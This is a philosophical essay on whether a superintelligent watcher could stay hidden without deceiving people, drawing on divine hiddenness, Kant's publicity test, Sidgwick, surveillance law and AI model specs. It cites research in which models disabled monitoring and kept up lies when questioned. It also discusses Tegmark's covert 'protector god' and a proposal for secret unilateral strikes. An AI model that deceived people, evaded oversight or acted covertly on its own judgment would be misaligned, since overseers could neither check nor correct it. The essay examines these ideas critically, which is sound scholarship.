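In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting huge amounts of data on people's internet use. Almost nobody risked punishment for looking things up, but some people seem to have become more careful. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views had been rising, but they dropped when the news broke and then kept falling.

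Interest in terrorism might have faded anyway, because the Boston Marathon bombing had happened only two months earlier. Penney didn't find the same pattern in articles on less sensitive subjects, but this comparison can't rule out every other cause. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) found something similar in Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. People searched less for terms that they might have expected to get them into trouble with the American government.

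In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) had some of her 255 participants read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. Among those who read it, the ones who thought such monitoring was justified became less willing to voice an opinion they believed most people didn't share. This is odd, since they approved of the watcher, but it fits Swinburne's point that the wish to please can influence people without any threat.

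These results count against the silent system. Suppose the nephew thinks there is a 1% chance that its records will one day become public. Going to a meeting of an unpopular political party is worth 5 to him, but he might lose 1,000 if his employer found out. His expected loss is 10, so he stays at home. Stealing his aunt's savings is worth 20,000 to him, and he might lose 200,000 if the records came out, but his expected loss is only 2,000. A silent system that people slightly distrusted could therefore stop him from going to a lawful meeting without stopping him from robbing his aunt.

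This matters for moral choice because some of the lawful acts that people avoid when watched are good, such as visiting a disgraced friend or defending somebody whom everyone hates. An enforcer with clear, published limits might discourage fewer of these good acts than a watcher that promises to do nothing, because people would know which acts it punished and could stop worrying about the rest.

People may also react differently to a machine than to a human watcher, though experiments on this have had mixed results. *Algorithmic versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments in which people recalled being monitored, came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm monitored them, or imagined working in a call centre. Those monitored by an algorithm felt less in control, complained more, and produced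 fewer or worse ideas than those monitored by a person. In the call-centre experiment, people felt better about algorithmic monitoring when its purpose was to help them improve rather than to evaluate them.

Raveendhran and Fast (2021) had found nearly the opposite in *Humans Judge, Algorithms Nudge*. People were more willing to have their behaviour tracked by technology alone, because they worried less about being judged badly. The difference may come from what people expected the monitor to do. An algorithm that collects information is less embarrassing than a supervisor, but one that evaluates people may seem like a judge they can't argue with.

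If people care less about a machine's opinion, an evident superintelligence that made no threats would put less pressure on them than an evident God. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, gave 866 people a chance to earn more by lying about the results of coin tosses or similar random outcomes. Those who reported to a machine cheated about three times as much as those who reported to a person, even when the machine had some human features. The researchers think that people want to look honest to other people and don't much mind how they look to a computer. But a superintelligence that could hold a conversation, remember someone's childhood and express disappointment might matter more to people than the software in these experiments.

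### Power that nobody can check

The nephew's 1% doubt is about what the system might do later, and a published promise can't remove that doubt unless someone could hold the system to the promise. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thinks nobody could. In his view, the problem with a superintelligence is its power over us, which it would have whether or not it watched anyone.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, borrows an account of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. A person dominates you if he can interfere in your choices without having to take account of your interests as you see them, even if he never interferes. A pet whose kind owner lets it roam the house is still only as free as the owner allows. Laws don't have to dominate people, because citizens can challenge them in public and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. Writers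 on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, so Sparrow concludes that even a friendly one would be our master.

Sparrow argues that even if a superintelligence never wanted to act against our interests, we would be lucky rather than free, because it still could. A system whose design made such wishes impossible might be different, but he doubts that we could build one, and he warns that fixed goals would be dangerous if the system had misunderstood our interests.

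Sparrow is writing about liberty, not moral worth, but the two connect through Pettit's test, which is that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks that looking into a superintelligence's cameras wouldn't reassure us, and that we would try to please it as dogs and cats try to please their owners. If so, a promise never to punish anyone wouldn't remove selfish motives from moral choices. The nephew might be honest with his aunt because he thought it wise to stay on good terms with the system.

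On Pettit's account, the limited system's promises could be worth having if courts or voters could inspect the system, overrule it and switch it off. People would then have a good reason not to worry about acts outside its limits. Without that control, the published limits would only be a statement of what the system currently intends. The table doesn't reflect this difference because its calculations take the rules as given.

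Luck (2024) replies in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's argument also applies to God, who would have the power to interfere as he pleased, and whom no one could overthrow or look in the eye as an equal. So if we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, we shouldn't want God to exist either. Someone who would be glad if there were a good God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the claim that we should want to be completely free.

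Luck compares two futures in which luxury has corrupted human beings, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one, a superintelligence that can't act against human interests lets them, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, a superintelligence stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although it contains a master. He says we should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as possible under a power that interferes only when interference is right.

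That rules out a good deal of interference. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, because the parent's freedom matters more than the small injustice, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. The limited system draws a similar line, though Luck is concerned with stopping people, not punishing them.

Sparrow could accept both judgments and still object, because a police force that answers to the public can stop the parent with the cigarette. Luck's story about the aliens answers this objection better, because in it the public itself is doing wrong and would not call the police. But we have to assume that the system judges correctly, and Luck says he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some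 unchecked power over their children because good care requires it. But parents' power ends when their children grow up, and nothing in Luck's proposal would end a superintelligence's power.

### Holding back without hiding

Samuel worries that an AI could be perfectly good and still leave no room for human choice, and she suggests that it might keep something like Hick's epistemic distance. She describes this distance as God staying out of human affairs to some degree so that people can develop agency and character. But Hick's term refers to a gap in what people know. A superintelligence could stay out of our affairs while everyone knew it was there, or run them in secret.

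Samuel's article mostly argues for restraint. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices, told her that an AI should leave people to decide when no option is best, as when a woman wants to become both a nun and a mother. Chang fears that if machines made such decisions, our skills and our sensitivity to what matters would waste away. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, said that even a godlike intelligence shouldn't decide for us what we want.

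Chang's fear applies to an adviser as well as an enforcer. If the nephew asked a superintelligence what to tell his aunt and always did as it advised, he would face no threat and might sincerely want to do right. But he would be responding to the advice rather than to his aunt's feelings, so on Arpaly's view he would seem to earn less credit than someone who had thought about her. A system that punished nobody might therefore still need to refuse to answer some questions.

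Samuel illustrates restraint with a story from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with the other sages about a legal question. To show that God was on his side, he made a tree uproot itself and a stream run backwards, and then a voice from heaven announced that he was right. Rabbi Yoshua answered that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority overruled Eliezer. Years later, the prophet Elijah said that God had smiled at this and said, "My children have triumphed over me".

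A legend can't tell us how people would behave, but this one describes something that Hick and Murray think very unlikely. The sages know that God exists and what he thinks, yet they vote against him, apparently without being overwhelmed or afraid. God doesn't need to hide from them, because he doesn't insist on getting his way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, suggested something very different when Samuel put the story to him. He imagines a system that works out what people would want if they knew everything it knows. If it found that most of them would want a certain laboratory in North Korea destroyed, he thinks it should destroy it, perhaps without telling anyone. He said the ethical thing might be for it to act as a "silent divine intervention", so that nobody would have to choose whether to listen to a voice that knows better. People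 who didn't know about the system wouldn't behave well out of fear of it, but they also couldn't object to what it did.

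## Whether a superintelligence could hide itself honestly

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has described an AI that would work much as Yudkowsky suggests. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) sets out twelve possible outcomes of building a superintelligence, including one he calls the "protector god". *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped to found, describes a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI that uses its power to make people happy. It intervenes only in ways that "preserve our feeling of control of our own destiny", and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

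Tegmark imagines a superintelligence that watches everyone closely and makes small changes that nobody notices. In the 1930s it might have given Hitler a stroke. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that would look like luck, and give people ideas for useful inventions while they sleep. He mentions two drawbacks. The AI would have to let some preventable suffering happen, because preventing all of it would give the AI away. Some religious people might also complain that it interferes with a divine plan in which people do good by their own choice.

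That complaint may be unfair, because hiding would not change people's motives. The nephew who looks after his aunt's money can't be trying to please a system he has never heard of, so if he leaves her savings untouched, he does it for his own reasons. She is also safe, because if he tried to empty the account, the bank's computers might keep failing until he gave up.

The nephew might still deserve credit for not stealing even if the AI would never have let him succeed. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagined that a man, Black, wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it. Black never has to act, because Jones does it for his own reasons, and Frankfurt thought Jones was as responsible as if Black hadn't been there. Plantinga would disagree if the AI stopped the nephew from choosing to steal. But Tegmark's AI could wait until the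 nephew had chosen to steal before stopping him, and he would then deserve blame for trying.

So a hidden protector could keep the aunt safe without giving her nephew a selfish reason to be honest, which no system that people know about could do. But it would need to hide from billions of people, and it is hard to see how it could do that without deceiving them.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

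Suppose the aunt has moved into a nursing home and her nephew has sold the piano from her flat. If he tells her the piano is still there, he lies, because he says something he believes is false so that she will believe it. If she asks about the piano and he says he dusted the flat on Sunday, he misleads her without saying anything false. If he never mentions the piano, he withholds the truth, and his silence also misleads her, because she has put him in charge of her things and assumes he would tell her. A neighbour who saw the removal van and kept quiet wouldn't be misleading her, because she doesn't expect him to report to her.

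Concealment means deliberately keeping people from knowing that a watcher exists or acts, and a watcher could do it by any of these methods. Kant thought the differences between them mattered. He told his students that a man who packs his luggage so that people will think he is going on a journey hasn't lied, because he hasn't declared anything, though most people would still feel tricked.

A God could stay hidden by withholding evidence, without lying. If he leaves the evidence ambiguous, he has told nobody anything false, and people who pray and hear nothing can't be sure that anyone refused to answer. Descartes set a stricter standard in his *Meditations* (1641). He argued that God would be a deceiver if he had given us a strong inclination to believe in physical objects, and no means of correcting it, when there were no such objects. Hunter-gatherers who never thought of a creator aren't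 strongly inclined to deny that there is one, so God hasn't deceived them by this standard. Someone whose honest search has led her to a religion without a God is closer to the case Descartes described.

People build machines, however, and building one leaves traces, including engineers' memories, contracts, chip orders and electricity bills. Tegmark suggests that an AI whose makers had handed over control might erase people's knowledge of it, which would be much worse than withholding that knowledge.

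A hidden superintelligence would also have to keep curious people from finding out. Suppose historians list ten crises and estimate that each had an even chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024, so a careful historian might suspect that something was helping. If the AI let her publish, it would be less well hidden. Otherwise it would have to tamper with her records or distract her, and do the same to anyone who came after her.

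People can also question a machine that talks. If the nephew asks an AI system whether anything is watching everyone, it can say yes, refuse to answer, or lie. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) reports tests that gave AI models goals that conflicted with what their developers wanted. Some models acted covertly, for example by switching off software meant to monitor them. When questioned afterwards, OpenAI's model o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers. The researchers set up these conflicts on purpose, so the figure doesn't measure how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. But the tests show how a secret act can lead to lies once people start asking questions.

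### The dilemma

Suppose the designers of a hidden protector want people like the nephew to act well for good reasons. If he knows about the system, it affects his choices just as an openly limited system would, and hiding it achieves nothing. If he doesn't know, his motives are his own, but he wrongly believes that his phone calls are private and that his aunt has nobody else to protect her. He never agreed to the system, and he can't object to it or vote against it. Like the nihilists in Lovering's argument, he is ignorant through no fault of his own.

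We often consent to things without knowing the details. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing which scalpel the surgeon will use, but she has to know that there will be an operation. The nephew can't consent in this way because he doesn't know there is anything to agree to.

The dilemma is less serious for a God. If God made us, he may not need our permission to watch us, just as parents don't need a baby's permission to put a monitor beside the cot. Hick's God also tells everyone the truth in the end. The designers of a superintelligence would be ordinary people with no such authority over others, and Tegmark's protector never has to reveal itself.

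People's knowledge of a watcher can be partial, though. They could know about it at one time and not at another, suspect that it exists without being sure, or know that it exists without knowing when it acts. Each of these might let the designers be honest and still protect people's choices.

### Agreeing and then forgetting

People might agree to have a hidden protector and then let it erase their memory of the agreement. Researchers already do something milder. *Deception in the Pursuit of Science* (Wendler and Miller, 2004) proposed that psychologists tell volunteers in advance that the experimenters will mislead them about some part of the study. Volunteers who accept this authorise the deception without knowing what it will be, and the experimenters explain everything at the end.

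This might be an honest solution for a group of adult volunteers on an island. They would choose the arrangement knowing what it was, and afterwards their good acts would not come from fear. But it wouldn't work for everybody. If 1% of eight billion people refused, 80 million people would know about the protector, and they would tell the others. The AI would have to make them forget against their will or give up hiding. Well over 100 million babies are also born each year, and none of them would have agreed to it.

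The volunteers would also be unable to change their minds, because they couldn't ask for release from an agreement they had forgotten. When Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, he knew why he was tied up, and the crew untied him afterwards. The AI could remind the volunteers for one month every ten years and ask whether they wanted to go on, which would leave them ignorant for the other 119 months. But they would be relying on the AI to remind them, and if it didn't, nobody would know that it had broken its promise.

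### Refusing to say

Designers could also have their AI systems neither confirm nor deny that anything is watching. American lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA gave this kind of reply in the 1970s, when a journalist asked for records about the ship. It requires no false statement, and it resembles the ambiguity that Hick thinks God left in the world.

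A refusal to answer can still be evidence of a watcher. Suppose the nephew thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden watcher and asks an AI system whether there is one. He expects the system to refuse every time if there is a watcher, but only one time in five if there isn't. When it refuses, he should raise his estimate to about 36%, because 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.18) is about 0.36. He learns nothing from the refusal only if the system would refuse whether or not there was a watcher. So the designers of a system that watched nobody would also have to refuse to reassure people.

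Even then, his 10% estimate would affect what he does, because a severe penalty puts pressure on people unless they think it very unlikely. To make a punishing watcher seem that unlikely, designers would have to discourage a reasonable suspicion, which would mislead people again.

A watcher that never punishes anyone doesn't have this problem, because people who suspect it exists have much less to fear. But people may still resent a refusal. The nephew expects his government, or the companies that make his phone, to tell him if something is listening to all his calls. If they say nothing, he will probably conclude that nothing is listening, and their silence will have misled him as his silence about the piano misled his aunt.

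### Announcing the policy and hiding the acts

The designers could also publish what the system does in general and keep its particular acts secret. Many employers do this. A shop may tell its staff that one customer in 200 is a tester hired to see how they behave, without saying which one. This doesn't deceive the staff, and anyone who dislikes the practice can argue against it or resign.

But an announced rule has to reach the people it affects. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*, changed the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week to see whether happier or sadder posts would affect what they wrote. The effects were tiny. The researchers said that users had consented by accepting the company's data policy, but many users were angry when they found out, and the journal published an expression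 of concern about consent. Few people read such policies, and it is hard to say they consented to something they didn't know about.

A watcher that has been honestly announced is no longer hidden. If the system checks few enough lies, the nephew can still be honest about his car when honesty doesn't benefit him. But that chance depends on the low rate of checking, which the designers have published, rather than on the watcher being hidden.

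If the nephew knew which lies the system checks for, he could avoid those and tell others. Hiding this makes the system better at enforcing its rules but does nothing to improve his motives. This is the most honest of the three proposals, but it gives Hick and Murray the least of what they wanted from hiding.

### Two tests for secrets

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a test for secret plans. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. He reasoned that if I can't announce my plan without making everyone resist it, the plan must threaten everyone with injustice. He thought rebellion failed this test because rebels can't announce their plans in advance, while a ruler can openly say that he will punish rebels. Many readers will doubt the test because it condemns rebellion even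 against a tyrant.

The protector god also fails this test. If the AI announced that it was running people's affairs in secret so that they would feel in control, they would stop feeling in control. Failing the test doesn't by itself make a secret unjust, since a surprise party fails it too. But everyone knows that friends sometimes plan parties in secret, and hardly anyone minds. The guest of honour also finds out on the night and can complain if she hated it. People haven't accepted being secretly managed by an AI, and they never learn what the protector god did.

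Researchers at the University of Zurich provided a real example, which came to light in 2025. They had used AI to write more than a thousand comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written as invented characters, including a man who said he had survived a rape. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and the researchers argued that the experiment couldn't have worked if people had known. That may be true, but Kant was suspicious of actions that work only if they are kept secret. The moderators and many members objected as soon as they found out.

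Kant's test allows some secrecy. In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), David Luban points out that officials can keep a secret while being open about their policy of keeping such secrets. A police force can announce that it taps phones when a judge agrees, though not whose phones it is tapping. A system that kept its checks secret but published its policy on them could pass the test in the same way.

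Kant warned that a plan can pass the publicity test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions. This severely limits the test's use in judging a superintelligence, since a tyrannical one could announce everything it meant to do and people's resistance wouldn't stop it.

John Rawls made publicity a condition of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asks which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. The principles have to be public, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else accepts them. A society that a protector secretly governs can't meet this condition.

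Someone might object that people who didn't know their own position might well choose a hidden protector, since any of them could be a victim of the war it would prevent. Rawls sets up the choice to exclude this option, so his condition alone won't persuade anyone who would rather be safe and deceived. He defends the condition because he thinks people are more likely to uphold just arrangements, and to respect themselves, when everyone can see that the arrangements treat them as equals. These are claims about psychology, and a hidden protector might be able to make people feel respected anyway.

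### Sidgwick's secret morality

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that acts are right if they produce the most happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he accepted that it may therefore be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. For example, breaking a promise might be right if it did a little good and nobody found out, but wrong if others followed the example. Sidgwick saw that people would behave worse if they believed this, so he concluded that the doctrine itself should be kept fairly secret, a position philosophers call esoteric morality.

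Tegmark's protector seems to follow Sidgwick's reasoning. If preventing a nuclear war requires secrecy, and people are happier not knowing, then a being that cares only about happiness ought to hide. If its makers thought hiding was wrong, they would have to explain why avoiding deception mattered more than preventing the war.

Bernard Williams attacked Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He imagined an elite who know the real principles and govern a population that they think unfit to know them. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he argued that it would be unreasonable to insist that people state every principle they live by, but reasonable to hope that our relations with one another don't depend on our misunderstanding them. The members of a family might still agree with their unspoken rules if somebody stated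 them, but the protector's relation to us would end if we understood it.

In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that the colonial image makes his view look worse than it is, because someone can have good reason to keep a particular act secret without belonging to a ruling class. They are right that much of the objection to his view depends on the image. Colonial governors weren't wiser than the people they governed, but a superintelligence might be. Still, a protector that secretly ran human affairs would be much more like a governor than a person who secretly breaks one promise. Sparrow would say that it dominated us even if it always judged well, since we couldn't contest what it did.

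Sidgwick's view also causes a problem that doesn't depend on elites. An AI that accepted the view would have reason to deny doing so, because people trust a machine more if they think it never deceives them. Its promise to be honest would sound the same as an honest machine's, so people couldn't find out which kind they had by asking. They would need a way to examine how it works or check what it had done.

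### Whether it is enough to feel private and free

Kirk Lougheed, a philosopher of religion, argues in *On the Axiology of a Hidden God* that God might hide in order to make the world better. Some people think it would be better if there were no God because they value privacy, independence and making sense of their own lives. Take privacy. If God knows exactly what it is like to be you, you have no mental privacy. But if God hides, you can still feel as if you have it, and you also get the benefits of God's existence, such as an afterlife and justice in the end. A world with a hidden God would then be better than one with no God or an obvious God.

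Replacing God with Tegmark's AI gives the following comparison:

| World | Protection | Privacy and independence |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Absent | Real, and people feel they have them |
| Hidden protector | Real, but people don't know about it | Mostly unreal, but people feel they have them |
| Evident protector | Real, and people know about it | Mostly absent, and people know it |

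A hidden protector looks like the best option if we count only what the other two worlds lack, but Lougheed points out that people in the hidden world lack something too, since they don't know they are protected. If God were evident, the victim of a terrible attack would have the comfort of knowing that God had a reason for allowing it, which she may lack if God hides. So the choice depends on whether it is better to feel private or to feel protected. Lougheed finds no principled way to decide and suspends judgment. Which is better may also depend on the person, because somebody who lives alone and in danger might gladly give up the feeling of privacy to know that help will come.

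The comparison assumes that feeling private is worth nearly as much as being private. Hendricks and Lougheed, in *Undermining the Axiological Solution to Divine Hiddenness*, report a strong counterexample from an anonymous referee. Someone hides cameras in Sally's bathroom and streams her baths online. She never finds out, so she feels as private as before, but hardly anyone would say she has lost little. They add that nobody would choose a wonderful life that was a trick everyone else was in on.

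They don't pursue that objection, and argue instead that feelings could favour a world without God just as easily. They mention a family stranded in Tenerife in 1981 after one of them was hospitalised with salmonella. The family prayed, and a woman in bright blue handed them four plane tickets and vanished, so they believed she was an angel. People can feel rescued whether or not there are angels. A godless world could therefore offer real privacy and the feeling of being looked after, which is the same kind of trade-off that a hidden God offers.

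The same argument seems weaker against an AI, because nobody would let a nuclear war happen in exchange for a feeling of safety. But someone who values real protection far more than the feeling of it should also value real privacy and independence far more than the feeling of them. Then the feeling of control that Tegmark's protector preserves isn't worth much, and the case for hiding has to rest on something else.

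The case for hiding could rest on moral motives, because hiding preserves real ones. The nephew is wrong to think nobody hears his calls, but he does care for his aunt. The example of Sally's cameras is therefore a weaker objection to an argument from moral choice than to Lougheed's argument from privacy. The nephew is still wrong, though, about how much depends on him. A diplomat who spent her life negotiating a peace treaty would deserve credit for her efforts even if the AI had arranged the peace, but she would be proud of an achievement that wasn't hers.

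Hendricks and Lougheed consider whether hiding would make God a deceiver. They suggest in a footnote that such deception might not make the world worse, because there is nothing bad about deceiving Nazis who are looking for Jews. This comparison is poor, since we may lie to the Nazis because they mean to commit murder, while the hidden protector would deceive everyone, including the most honest people it protects.

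### What present rules allow

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), lawyers complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a German law that let the state open letters and listen to phone calls without telling those affected. The court heard the complaint without requiring proof that the lawyers had been watched, because secrecy would otherwise have protected the law from challenge. It upheld the law but said that states may watch people secretly only where this is strictly necessary to protect democratic institutions, and with adequate safeguards. It also valued a rule that officials must tell people afterwards, once doing so would no longer defeat the purpose of the surveillance.

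In *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights said that the law must make clear when and how the police may tap phones, but needn't let a suspect predict when they will tap his phone and adapt his behaviour. A policy can therefore be public while the individual acts it permits stay secret.

Later cases concern systems that could watch nearly everyone. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court found that Russia had violated the right to privacy by requiring phone companies to give the security services direct access to calls. People who suspected they were being tapped had little chance in a Russian court unless they could already prove it. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises and supervises it, but found Britain's safeguards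 inadequate.

A protector god would fail at the start because no published law would authorise it. A system might pass if it had public rules and independent inspectors and later notified the people it had watched. The court assumes, though, that inspectors can understand and stop the watcher. That is reasonable for a police force, but nobody knows whether it would be for a watcher far cleverer than its inspectors.

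By contrast, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Its main duties have applied since August 2026. This requirement doesn't cover systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards, unless the public uses them to report crimes. Article 50 also requires anyone using AI to recognise people's emotions, or to sort them by their physical features, to inform the people concerned, with a similar exception for detecting, preventing and investigating crime.

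A superintelligence that only watched would mostly escape the duty to identify itself, because it wouldn't interact with anyone. If it slipped ideas into people's sleep, it might break Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. But the ban applies only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so an AI that secretly steered people towards better choices might be legal. The Act also doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government that wanted a hidden watcher would probably build it for one of those purposes.

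The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells them never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. They may decline to share information, but they shouldn't create false impressions, even with technically true statements. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if a model is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, which is close to Kant's test.

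The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise set a default that models should not mislead users, including by deliberately leaving out something that would materially change a user's understanding. They still let models keep some information confidential.

A superintelligence that followed Anthropic's rules could refuse to tell the nephew whether it was watching him, but it couldn't say that it wasn't. OpenAI's rule would make even the refusal awkward, because few things would change his understanding of his life more than learning that he had a secret guardian. The companies can rewrite these rules, which mostly govern what a model communicates and so would do less to stop a company from running a separate system that never talked to anyone.

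European data protection law fills part of that gap. Article 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned to tell that person, normally within a month. An exception applies if telling people would seriously impair the purpose of using the data, and a hidden protector's makers would no doubt claim it. But an organisation that relies on this exception must still protect people's rights, including by making the information public. The makers might not have to tell the nephew that their system had read his bank records, but they would have to disclose publicly that it reads such records.
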